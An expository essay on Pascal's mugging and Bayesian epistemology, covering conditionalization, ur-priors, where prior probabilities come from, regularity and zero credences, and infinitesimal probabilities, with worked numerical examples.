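# Should Prior Probabilities Ever Change? Bayesian Priors and the Mugger's Offer

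## The mugger's offer and the Bayesian way to weigh it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory and epistemology. A stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises in return a benefit so enormous that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth the money. Most people would refuse. The standard theory of rational choice, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, appears to favour accepting. Philosophers disagree about whether and where the theory goes wrong. The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite.

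Much depends on the probability that the stranger will do as he says. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and have a rule for revising them when evidence comes in. They need to assign this probability before the stranger has offered any proof, and they need to know what to do with it if he then does something astonishing.

### Two muggings

In the first version, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and claims to have "magic powers from outside the Matrix". He threatens to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he does not get the money.

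The four arrows in the stranger's number are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below.

Yudkowsky chose 3↑↑↑↑3 because it is enormous yet takes almost no space to write down. He was assuming a complexity penalty, which halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. The stranger's story gets a low probability under this penalty, since a full description would have to include the outside world, its machinery and the man's connection to it. But another arrow adds only a few bits to the description, so the stakes grow far more than the probability falls. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability written as a decimal point, enough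 zeros to fill a Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives more or less 3↑↑↑↑3. He worried about an artificial reasoner that would do this calculation and act on it, where a person would laugh. He did not think one should pay, but admitted that he could not say why.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned the threat into a promise. In his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Pascal into handing over a wallet containing 10 livres. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers him 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal refuses because a promise of 20,000 livres is much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100, and he doubts that the man has so much. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite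 quantity of happy life, and asks how probable Pascal thinks this is. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the probability that he has them and would also keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). After hearing these figures, the mugger makes his final offer of 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life.

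The mugger's case rests on expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility:

EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose the act for which this sum is highest. Pascal values happy days in strict proportion to their number, and his 10 livres are worth one such day, or 1 util. So:

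- EU(pay) = 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 utils
- EU(refuse) = 0

An offer of 10¹⁶ days would have left him indifferent. When offered 10¹⁸ days, he can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The two muggers' offers differ greatly in size, and Yudkowsky came to think that this mattered. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he says he would happily assign a probability below 1 in 10¹⁸ to a random person having the powers Bostrom's mugger claims. Anyone who agrees can turn that mugger down by ordinary arithmetic. A complexity penalty reaches 10⁻¹⁸ after only 60 bits, and a story about another dimension plausibly needs more than that. No comparable answer works against an offer the size of 3↑↑↑↑3.

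Yudkowsky is right about the problem he meant to raise, but Bostrom's mugger has a different advantage because he hears Pascal's probability before he names the reward. If Pascal had said 10⁻³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² happy days. Pascal's concession was to give one probability for *any* promise, even though he had just insisted that larger sums of money were less likely to arrive. Some philosophers would have him apply the same reasoning to happy days, for instance through a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability in proportion to the number of people he alone could supposedly help.

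Neither mugger's argument needs infinite value, which would make it easier to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that an infinitely good outcome violates one of the axioms behind expected utility theory, which assigns every outcome a real number. Critics of the Wager can also argue that the infinite prospects cancel because there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists. Finite prospects cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. If the chance that paying saves the 3↑↑↑↑3 people is even slightly higher than the chance that it dooms them, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still vast. When Bostrom's Pascal raises his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

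The mugger does need an agent whose utility keeps rising, and Pascal's has no upper limit. Strictly, though, the offer of 10¹⁸ days would work on anyone who shares Pascal's estimate of the odds and values those days at more than 10¹⁶ wallets.

### How evidence moves a credence

The probabilities in these sums are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis just before a given piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the credence once the agent has taken that evidence into account. Both terms are relative to the evidence. Bostrom's mugger points to his pale face and black clothes as marks of an Operator before Pascal gives his figure of 10⁻¹⁶. That figure is therefore a posterior with respect to the mugger's appearance and a prior with respect to whatever he does next. For this reason LessWrong's *Priors*, an entry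 in that forum's glossary, treats the phrase "updating your priors" as a convenient but inaccurate shorthand. The reasoner leaves the prior unchanged and uses it to calculate a posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

The rule for the calculation is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing else, an agent's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given E:

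new credence in H = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with litmus paper. Someone has credence 1/2 that a liquid is acid, but thinks that if the paper turns red, the probability of acid is 9/10. When the paper turns red, their credence in acid should rise to 9/10, because they are only applying a judgement they had already made about what red paper would mean.

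For very small probabilities, odds are more convenient. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability that H is false. Bayes' rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets it out, then comes to a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* works through a medical case. About 1 blood donor in 100,000 has HIV. A screening test comes out positive for 99.7% of infected donors and for 0.2% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 500 to 1. The test is good, but the prior was very low, so a donor who tests positive has odds of infection of 1 to 200, well under a 1% chance.

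One can also count evidence in bits. A likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. Updating then means adding bits, so someone who starts at −30 bits and receives 5 bits of evidence ends at −25, still deeply sceptical. Credences of exactly 0 and 1 lie at minus and plus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can shift them.

Large amounts of evidence are more common than they sound. Twenty bits of evidence correspond to a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576 to 1, and Yudkowsky points out that anyone can collect that much evidence by tossing a coin twenty times and writing down the results. The exact sequence had a probability of about one in a million beforehand, but the observer now has no trouble believing it occurred.

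### A gap in the sky

The mugger's face and clothes are weak evidence that he is an Operator. Plenty of pale men dress in black, and if Operators do so twice as often as everyone else, his appearance provides one bit of evidence.

*Pascal's Muggle* describes stronger evidence. The mugger says "Behold!", and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. Yudkowsky puts the likelihood ratio at a billion to one or more, because that morning he would have given the sight a probability below 10⁻⁹. But the sight's rarity settles only the denominator of the ratio, the probability of seeing it if the mugger is lying. If genuine Operators would produce such a sight only one time in a thousand, the ratio drops to a million. Suppose, though, that a billion is right and that Bostrom's Pascal sees the same thing.

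| Hypothesis | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger has the powers | 1 to 10¹⁵ | 1 to 10⁶ |
| He has them and will keep his promise | 1 to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 10⁷ |

Pascal began at about −53 bits on the second hypothesis, received 30 bits of evidence, and is now at −23. Even after seeing the sky tear open, he puts the odds at ten million to one against getting his happy days. This follows directly from his prior, though it may look obstinate. The evidence changes his decision much more than his opinion. The offer of 10¹⁸ days now has an expected value of 10¹¹ utils, or some 270 million years of happiness, for the same 10 livres.

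The gap between the two rows does not close. An Operator who keeps his word and one who breaks it can both set fire to the sky, so the display gives Pascal no help in telling them apart. A second sign, as strong as the first and independent of it, would bring the odds on the powers to 1,000 to 1 in favour. His credence that the mugger will deliver would stop at about one in ten, the share he allowed for honesty at the outset. (Independence is a lot to ask. If Pascal is hallucinating the first gap, he may well hallucinate the second.)

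### Three questions

This small calculation runs together three questions that the literature on priors does not always keep apart.

Bayesians agree that credences may change when evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists conditionalization as one of the two norms that most Bayesians regard as the core of their view, the other being that credences should obey the laws of probability. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* collects eight complaints against conditionalization but still describes it as widely endorsed. The complaints concern matters such as how to correct an earlier mistake, what to do when evidence is lost and how to treat a newly invented theory. They have led some authors to propose a different rule, but under that rule, too, an agent's credences depend on her evidence. Nobody in this debate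 thinks that Pascal should keep his credence at 10⁻¹⁶ after seeing the burning sky.

It is harder to say whether the standards behind the credences may change as well. Ye distinguishes two uses of the word "prior" in *It Can Be Rational to Change Priors*. The first is the credence an agent held before a given piece of evidence, which nobody can change because it is in the past. The second is a hypothetical credence function that represents the agent's evidential standards. Other writers call this an ur-prior, and an agent could exchange one ur-prior for another. According to a widely held norm, a rational agent does not do so without new evidence.

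If Pascal only conditionalizes, he ends up at a million to one against the mugger's powers. But if he decides that starting at one in a quadrillion was a blunder, and that a sensible person would have started at one in a million, the same gap in the sky takes him to 1,000 to 1 *in favour*. Yudkowsky says he would react in the second way, asking whether he had been wrong to think something all but impossible once he met strong evidence for it. The obvious worry is double counting, because Pascal has already used the gap as evidence for the mugger's powers. He needs to explain why he may use it again as evidence against his own prior.

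The last question, which belongs to decision theory, is whether Pascal, once his credences have properly changed, should act on his new credences or on the plan that looked best under his old ones. Usually it makes no difference. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal decides in advance how to treat the muggers he expects to meet the next day. If he trusts himself to conditionalize correctly, the best plan is to accept exactly the offers he would accept on the spot.

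His friend Arnauld then asks him to allow for mistakes. Suppose half the muggers deserve a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and half a credence of 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell which are which. One of them strikes him as the more honest sort and offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. In the alley, Pascal expects to get 1.5 utils for giving up 1, so his credences favour paying. Judged by his credences from the day before, his impression of the mugger is worthless and the right credence is the average of the two, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The offer is then worth only 0.75 utils, so those earlier credences favour refusing.

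Here the conflict arises from an error that Pascal can foresee, but it can also arise without such an error. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor asks for money if a coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, the predictor rewards anyone who would have paid on tails.

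## What a prior is and when it is set

Bostrom's Pascal gave his figure of 10⁻¹⁶ while facing the mugger. The figure may simply be his opinion at that moment, or it may be the result of applying standards he had held for years to a new case. Of these, he could later revise only the standards.

A historian is about to read a newly discovered eyewitness account of Julius Caesar crossing the Rubicon. She is already almost certain that Caesar existed, because she knows about the coins and the official documents. That near-certainty is her prior with respect to the account. Without the coins, the documents and everything else she has learned, she would be left with only a view of how strongly such things would support Caesar's existence if she came across them. This view is her ur-prior. She may never have held it as an opinion, since there was probably never a time when she knew nothing, but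 she relies on it whenever she weighs evidence. Ye argues that it can even be rational for her to exchange it for another if doing so helps her get new information.

### Two rules and a mistake

Ordinary conditionalization starts from the agent's previous credences. Ur-prior conditionalization goes back to the ur-prior every time:

- Conditionalization: cr₁(H) = cr₀(H | E)
- Ur-prior conditionalization: cr(H) = up(H | T)

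Here cr₀ and cr₁ are the agent's credences before and after learning E, up is the ur-prior, T is all the evidence the agent now has, and the vertical bar means "given".

The two rules agree for a careful agent with a good memory who started from the ur-prior. Suppose the mugger's black clothes and pale face double the odds that he is an Operator who will keep his promise. Pascal's odds of 1 to 10¹⁶ must then have been 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ before he noticed the clothes and face. If the gap in the sky is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion, Pascal can multiply those earlier odds by 2 and later by a billion, or go back to them and multiply by 2 billion in one step. Either way he ends at 1 to 10⁷. According to *Defeasible Conditionalization*, a paper about agents with gaps in their priors, this equivalence holds for standard Bayesian updating but not for some of its relatives.

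The rules give different results when the agent makes a mistake. In a case from Meacham, someone learns E₁, updates wrongly, and then learns E₂. She could condition her mistaken credences on E₂, or return to her original credences and condition those on E₁ and E₂ together.

Suppose Pascal is in her place and considers only whether the mugger has the powers. The gap in the sky should move his odds from 1 to 10¹⁵ to 1 to 10⁶, but he is frightened, drops three zeros and arrives at 1 to 1,000. The mugger then rises into the air, which Pascal correctly treats as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

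| Method | Odds after the gap | Odds after the levitation |
|---|---|---|
| Building on the mistake | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Going back to the ur-prior | 1 to 10⁶ | 1 to 1,000 |

More evidence will not make the two rows agree, because each new piece multiplies the odds in both by the same ratio. If Pascal builds on his mistake, his odds will always be 1,000 times too high.

Meacham shows that whether ordinary conditionalization recommends the top row depends on how one states the rule. If it governs only the latest step, Pascal should indeed go to even odds. If it governs the step from every earlier moment to the present, he should have both even odds, because of what he believed after the gap, and odds of 1 to 1,000, because of what he believed before it, which is impossible. A weaker version only forbids the combination of believing one thing, learning E₂ and then failing to condition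 on it. Pascal could have complied by never making the mistake, but now that he has made it, the rule does not require him to correct it.

A defender of conditionalization can reply that the rule describes ideal agents, who never update wrongly. Meacham finds this reading reasonable, but he also wants a rule for people who make mistakes. Pascal needs such a rule. When he finds the missing zeros and lowers his odds from even to 1 to 1,000, he changes his mind without any new evidence about the mugger. An onlooker might accuse him of tampering with his prior, but his ur-prior has not changed.

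The two rules also treat lost evidence differently. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads becomes certain of heads. If she later forgets the result, her credence should presumably go back to about 1/2, but conditionalization makes certainties permanent. Ur-prior conditionalization uses only the evidence she has now, so it lets her credence go back. Meacham mentions a related case, in which a moving shadow makes a woman certain that someone is behind her, until she turns round and sees a tree in the wind. Pascal would be in her position if he became certain that the sky had opened and then found a projector on the roof.

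### Whether it was set at the beginning of time

Meacham's survey of what philosophers have meant by "ur-prior" gives little support to the idea that an ur-prior is a number set at the beginning of time, before any evidence could have influenced it.

Some people use "prior" to mean the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence at all. These credences are not set at any particular time, just as the consequences of a set of axioms are not. On some accounts of evidence, such as the philosopher David Lewis's, every thinker has some evidence, because perceptual experiences and memories count.

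Others mean the agent's actual initial credences. The ur-prior is then set at the start of that agent's mental life, not at the start of the universe. It cannot change afterwards, which leads to odd results. Meacham imagines a robot switched on with a piece of evidence already in its memory. If the evidence is later deleted, the robot should be able to become less confident, but its initial credences included the evidence, so the rule keeps it as certain as before. A being that had always existed would have no initial credences. And as an infant, Pascal surely had no coherent opinions about Operators of the Seventh Dimension. Meacham considers letting such an agent use the rational credence function closest to its initial one, but the proposal so far lacks the measure of closeness it needs.

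A third reading treats the ur-prior as a pattern in an agent's credences, not something set at a particular time. Any function counts as her ur-prior if conditioning it on her evidence at each moment of her life gives her credences at that moment. Several functions may meet this condition, or none may. This reading requires little beyond the ordinary Bayesian apparatus, and Meacham thinks it improves on plain conditionalization. But it doesn't help Pascal with his lost zeros, because if no single function fits both his mistaken credences and his other ones, nothing he does afterwards can satisfy the rule.

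Meacham finds it most promising to treat ur-priors as evidential standards, which depend on the agent's state of mind at a given time. These standards might be her dispositions to form beliefs, her views about what she ought to believe given various evidence, or her intentions. They are the standards she has now, and they can change. Suppose that two theories fit the data equally well, but one is simpler and the other is better at unifying different phenomena. A scientist who comes to care more about unification will shift her credence towards the second theory, though she has observed nothing new. Conditionalization forbids this shift, but ur-prior conditionalization permits it because her ur-prior has changed.

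A drawback of the rule is that it connects credences to standards but doesn't specify when the standards may change. Meacham notes that one might accept this and deny that any further norms govern the change. Someone who thinks that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences can answer that the standards a person *ought* to have never change, even if her actual standards do.

### Where the first numbers come from

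Even an ur-prior with a definite date needs some justification for its numbers. Subjective Bayesians ask only for coherence, so Pascal may start at 10⁻³, 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻⁴⁰, provided that his credences obey the laws of probability. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that this is far too lenient. His character Ira begins life certain that the moon is made of green cheese, and his credences are coherent. The subjectivist has to call Ira rational and say that he should remain certain whatever evidence astronauts bring back. A subjectivist could forbid certainty about anything that might be false, but would still have to call Ira rational if his credence were 0.99.

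Objective Bayesians impose further constraints. The best known is the principle of indifference, under which an agent should spread her credence evenly over the possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities can depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Indifference about length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less, but indifference about the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square centimetres, gives 1/4. Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013) extends the worry to cases that look easy, such as a prize behind one of three doors. Indifference over the inverse of the distance from some point to the left of the doors would favour the leftmost door, so using distance instead requires an argument. The principle doesn't help in Pascal's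 alley either, because "the mugger will deliver" and "he will not" are two possibilities, yet nobody thinks Pascal should start by giving each a probability of 1/2.

A complexity penalty sets a hypothesis's prior according to the length of its description. This comes closest to a prior set at the beginning of time, because the result does not depend on who calculates it or when. It does depend on the language of the description, and changing the language can lengthen one hypothesis's description and shorten another's. The usual formal versions also ignore a program's running time and memory use, as Yudkowsky points out in his original post on the mugging. This is why the mugger can raise the stakes so much with little added penalty.

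In *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, Lin (2025) instead starts with the posteriors an agent ought to be able to reach, then uses conditionalization to find which priors would allow them. Lin's motto is "Think ahead, work backward." The simplest requirement, from the philosopher Abner Shimony, is that for every hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence would raise the agent's credence in it above 1/2.

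This requires more than a credence above zero. Suppose a scientist wonders whether all ravens are black. She gives credence 1/2 to the first non-black raven being the first one she observes, 1/4 to its being the second, and so on. This leaves at most an infinitesimal credence, positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction, for "all ravens are black". If she gives the hypothesis that infinitesimal, each black raven she observes roughly doubles its odds, but no finite number of doublings turns an infinitesimal into an ordinary number, so she can never come to believe it.

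Lin also wants credences to converge on the truth as evidence accumulates, and this aim can tightly constrain the choice of prior. Suppose a statistician is trying to find an unknown curve from noisy data points, without assuming that it has any particular shape. She considers a series of models, the kth of which divides the horizontal axis into 2ᵏ equal intervals and allows the curve a different constant height on each. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1998, under two standard technical assumptions, that her posteriors will close in on the true curve, whichever it is, only if her prior credence in the kth model falls faster than 1/2ᵏ, and even faster than 1/k!. A complexity penalty assumes from the outset that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, whereas Lin derives a preference for simplicity from the aim of finding the truth. Lin argues that spreading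 credence evenly over the models would defeat that aim.

The theorem concerns curves and, in a second version, the sorting of objects into classes, so it does not give a prior probability for the mugger's claim. The more general requirements do not narrow the choice of prior much either. A Pascal who starts at 10⁻³ and one who starts at 10⁻¹⁶ would both become almost certain of the mugger's powers after enough independent signs, so both are open-minded. They differ only in how many signs they need, which is what the mugger's victim wants to know.

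Beddor looks to the world instead. He is a reliabilist, which means that he takes a belief to be justified if it tends to be true across situations relevantly like the believer's own. To apply this to credences, he measures how accurate a credence is in each such situation and takes the average. One of his measures is:

accuracy = 1 − (truth value − credence)²

The truth value is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if false. Suppose it rains in one of two relevant situations. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy situation and 0.19 in the dry one, which averages 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66, and a credence of 0.5 has the highest average, 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence equals the share of relevant situations in which the proposition is true. An ur-prior is justified only if its average is high enough, and Beddor suggests that "high enough" means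 the highest the agent can achieve.

This view implies that Ira's opinions are not justified, at least if he lives in a world like ours. It also implies that a person may have a bad ur-prior and be unable to discover this by reflection. Suppose Ira's standards are counter-inductive, so that each green emerald makes him expect the next one to be some other colour. Judged by his own standards, conditionalizing on them is the best he can do. Beddor replies that Ira would do better by conditionalizing an inductive ur-prior that he does not have. Beddor leaves open whether Ira's opinions would be justified if a benevolent demon arranged his world, and all similar ones, to fit them.

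Applied to the mugger, the proposal implies that if there are no Operators in any situation relevantly like Pascal's, the most reliable ur-prior gives them a credence of exactly 0, and no display could then persuade him. Beddor mentions a graded version, in which remoter possibilities count for less instead of not at all, and this could avoid the problem. The measure of accuracy also barely distinguishes between very small credences. If there are no Operators, a credence of 10⁻³ in their existence has an accuracy of 0.999999, and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ improves on that by only about one part in a million. But Pascal has to multiply his credence by an enormous reward, so the choice between these two credences changes the result by a factor of 10 trillion.

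### Priors that nobody has

Pascal presumably had no credence about Operators of the Seventh Dimension until the mugger asked him for one. No one could have a credence ready for every hypothesis a stranger might propose. If a prior is a complete list of such credences, people do not have priors, and it is hard to see what they would keep or revise.

*Defeasible Conditionalization* starts from the observation that people rarely have all the conditional credences that the standard rule requires, and can rarely fill the gaps in a way they could justify. It proposes that they condition on the part of the evidence about which they do have a view, and withdraw the conclusion if a view based on more of the evidence conflicts with it. Suppose Pascal gives credence 0.1 to a stranger's keeping a promise, but 0.9 if the stranger has kept his word before. When he meets a stranger who has kept his word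 before, he should use 0.9. The case is harder if he has a view about strangers (0.1) and a view about people who can open the sky (0.9), but none about strangers who can open the sky. Neither view is based on more of the evidence than the other, so he can't choose between them by preferring the more specific one.

Lin denies that the gaps are a failing. Coherence concerns how credences fit together. It would be incoherent to think "the mugger has the powers and will keep his promise" more likely than "the mugger has the powers", but it is not incoherent to have no credence in either. On this view, an agent needs only credences that she *could* extend to a complete set without breaking the laws of probability. Lin then separates revising a credence, which conditionalization covers, from forming one where the agent had none. Forming a credence requires other guidance, which Lin thinks requirements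 such as open-mindedness provide. This also answers the complaint that such requirements add nothing because a complete prior already settles every posterior.

The distinction matters most when someone encounters a new theory. Meacham describes a person who gives credence 0.4 to one theory and 0.6 to the only rival she knows of, then hears of a third theory that is incompatible with both. Her credences already add up to 1. If that means she gave the third theory a credence of 0, conditionalization will keep it at 0, however attractive the theory is. One response is that she had no credence in it, not even 0, and that her set of hypotheses has grown. Another is that her evidential standards have changed.

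Neither description gives her a way to choose the number. Lin cites a guideline from the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage that she should assign credences now as if she had thought of the new theory at the start of the inquiry, given it a suitable prior then, and conditionalized ever since. For Pascal, this means asking how likely he would have thought Operators before he met the man, and then counting the man's appearance and his story once each as evidence.

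### Did the prior change or the credence?

An online discussion of Pascal's mugging shows how easily people mix up the senses of "prior". One participant argued that people have no real prior, only something like one that they build from experience. On this view, we consider the mugger's story so improbable that we expect no evidence ever to convince us. If he then displayed his powers, we would raise our prior enough for the display to convince us, and it would be wrong to say that the prior had been that high all along. Another participant replied that this was an ordinary Bayesian update under a different name. The story's probability might start at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or lower, far too small to notice in daily life, and sufficiently strong evidence could still convince us.

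The defender of ordinary updating used "prior" to mean the credence held just before the display. The other participant meant the ur-prior, the standard for judging how much a display counts as evidence. Each could be right about some possible Pascal, and we can sometimes use arithmetic to work out which of them is right in a given case.

Suppose his odds that the mugger has powers were 1 to 10¹⁵ before the display and are 1,000 to 1 in favour after it. That is a change by a factor of 10¹⁸, or about 60 bits. If he had always thought that a burning gap in the sky would be 60 bits of evidence, he has merely conditionalized. If he had thought it would be 30 bits, conditionalization explains only 30 of the 60 bits, and he must have made a mistake or changed his standards.

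Whether Pascal's prior changed then depends largely on what his standards were. If they consist in his dispositions, the fact that the display convinced him suggests that he was disposed to be convinced, whatever he expected of himself. The defender of ordinary updating can then easily say that his prior stayed the same. But Meacham points out that a rule telling people to believe what they are disposed to believe is trivial unless it also requires the dispositions to be rational. If Pascal's standards consist in his views about what he ought to believe, his prior may really have changed, because he may sincerely have thought that no display should ever persuade him and now think otherwise.

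He may also have had no view about burning skies. In that case he is forming his prior for the first time, so it is misleading to say that he "changed" it. Under the guideline from de Finetti and Savage, he would work out what he should have thought before he saw the sky open, which is hard to do impartially afterwards.

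## How small a prior can be before no evidence can overcome it

Evidence could persuade Bostrom's Pascal that the mugger has the powers he claims. Pascal needs about 50 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and one burning gap in the sky supplies 30 of them. A more sceptical victim would need more, and some could never get enough. The table lists priors from easiest to hardest to shift. A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol.

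| Prior | Evidence needed for even odds | Can anyone get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 bits | Yes, from 333 coin tosses |
| 1 in a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits | Not in a human lifetime |
| Infinitesimal | more than any finite number of bits | Only by learning something that itself had an infinitesimal credence |
| 0 | no number of bits is enough | Only by learning something that itself had credence 0, and only on some accounts |

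### Zero

Conditionalization can never move a prior of 0. "H and E" cannot be more probable than H alone, so if H has credence 0, its posterior is 0 divided by the positive probability of E, which is 0. The posterior stays at 0 even if the mugger tears open the sky repeatedly.

Many Bayesians therefore hold that a rational agent gives credence 0 only to what she has ruled out completely, such as a contradiction. Philosophers call this requirement regularity. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a version of it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

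Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, rejects all the main arguments for regularity, the principle that only impossibilities should get credence 0. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms worried that someone who starts at 0 will never believe the hypothesis, whatever she sees. They also pointed out that an agent ought to be able to learn anything she has not ruled out, but conditionalizing on evidence with credence 0 means dividing by zero. Skyrms added that someone with credence 0 in the mugger's powers should think it fair to give away a ticket that obliges her to pay a dollar if he has them, even though she cannot gain by this and might lose. Finally, if credence 0 means impossible, an agent who gives it to something she thinks possible seems to misreport her state of mind.

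Easwaran replies that a single number was never meant to represent everything about a belief. An agent also has conditional credences and a range of possibilities she has not excluded. She can refuse to give away the ticket, even though its expected value is exactly 0, because she sees that giving it away could make her worse off but not better off. She can also follow Karl Popper and treat conditional credences as basic instead of calculating them by division. She can then conditionalize on something that had credence 0, and her credence in a hypothesis can rise from 0 to any value, provided that the evidence also started at 0.

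The main trouble for regularity comes from cases with too many possibilities. Suppose a dart is equally likely to hit any part of a board. It has a probability of 1/n of hitting a strip down the middle that takes up 1/n of the board. The centre line lies inside every such strip, however narrow, so no positive real number is small enough to be the probability of hitting it.

Giving some lines more credence than others would not allow every line to have a positive credence. At most 10 lines can have a credence of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on, because the total cannot exceed 1. One could therefore list all the lines with positive credence, though the list might be endless. But the board has uncountably many vertical lines, too many for any list to include. Nearly every line must therefore have a credence of 0, even though the centre of the dart will land on one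 of the lines.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives a similar case, in which an agent spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Her credence that the bias lies between a and b is b − a, so her credence that the coin is exactly fair is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0, yet her opinions don't seem incoherent. One response is to replace regularity with a comparative version, which requires her to consider a fair coin more probable than a contradiction even though both get 0. Easwaran does not claim to have refuted regularity, but Alan Hájek's *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* argues directly that rationality does not require it.

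Pascal can accept all of this and still have no reason to start at 0. The lines on the dartboard get 0 because there are uncountably many of them and nothing favours one over another. The hypothesis that this man has magic powers doesn't have uncountably many equally good rivals. Popper's approach also wouldn't help a Pascal who did start at 0, because it helps only when the evidence itself had credence 0, and a burning sky is merely improbable.

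### Infinitesimals

Lewis and Skyrms hoped to save regularity with infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary fraction. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson showed that one can add infinitesimals to the real numbers and keep the usual rules of arithmetic. In the resulting system, the hyperreals, every line on the dartboard can have a positive credence.

A fair lottery with one ticket for each natural number seems to call for such credences. If every ticket has the same positive real probability, enough tickets will take the total past 1. If every ticket has probability 0, the total is 0, not 1. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) concludes that giving each ticket a probability, and getting the probability of any set of tickets by summing, requires going beyond the real numbers.

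*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes how a person with an infinitesimal credence might behave. Its character Rene would gladly accept a free ticket to a lottery with a $10 prize and an infinitesimal chance of winning, but would not pay any sum for it, however small. Someone with an infinitesimal credence in the mugger's promise would treat his offer the same way. An infinitesimal multiplied by any finite reward is still infinitesimal, so no finite promise would be worth even a penny.

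Philosophers disagree about whether infinitesimal probabilities make sense. In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued against them by imagining two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever, with the second coin starting one second after the first. Both runs are the same sort of sequence, so each should have the same probability, p, of coming up all heads. The first coin's tosses after its opening toss match the second coin's tosses one for one, so they should also come up all heads with probability p. But that probability must be 2p, because they leave out one toss that had a 1/2 chance of heads. Since p equals 2p only if p is 0, p cannot be infinitesimal.

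Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, answer that this argument assumes a particular mathematical model, in which the tosses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that removing the first leaves a run just like the original. One could instead say that there are N tosses, where N is an infinitely large whole number in Robinson's system. Removing one then leaves N − 1, and it would be unsurprising if the shorter run were more likely to come up all heads. They also consider an idealized fair spinner and prove that no selection of the usual assumptions about it determines a single mathematical model, with or without infinitesimals. Intuitions about coins and spinners are therefore probably not enough to settle the matter.

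For the mugger's victim, the outcome matters less than it may seem, because an infinitesimal prior is almost as hard to raise as a prior of 0. A burning sky could not raise it to an ordinary credence, just as black ravens could not in Lin's example. Easwaran points out that only evidence that itself has an infinitesimal credence can raise it that far. If Pascal learned that the dart had hit either the centre line or one other particular line, his credence in the centre line would jump from an infinitesimal to 1/2, but no one can see that precisely. Lewis wanted regularity so that evidence could overcome any prior. Infinitesimals let him keep regularity, but ordinary evidence still cannot overcome an infinitesimal prior.

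### A hundred coin tosses

Evidence can overcome any prior that is an ordinary number above zero, however small. As with Yudkowsky's twenty coin tosses, someone who tosses a coin 100 times and writes down the results ends up believing in a sequence whose prior probability was about 1 in 10³⁰.

Her record is strong evidence even if she misreads one toss in a thousand. She will still get the whole sequence right about 90% of the time. A mistake could produce any of a huge number of wrong sequences, so the chance that she makes one and writes down a particular wrong sequence is below 1 in 10³¹. The likelihood ratio for the sequence she recorded is therefore more than 10³¹ to 1.

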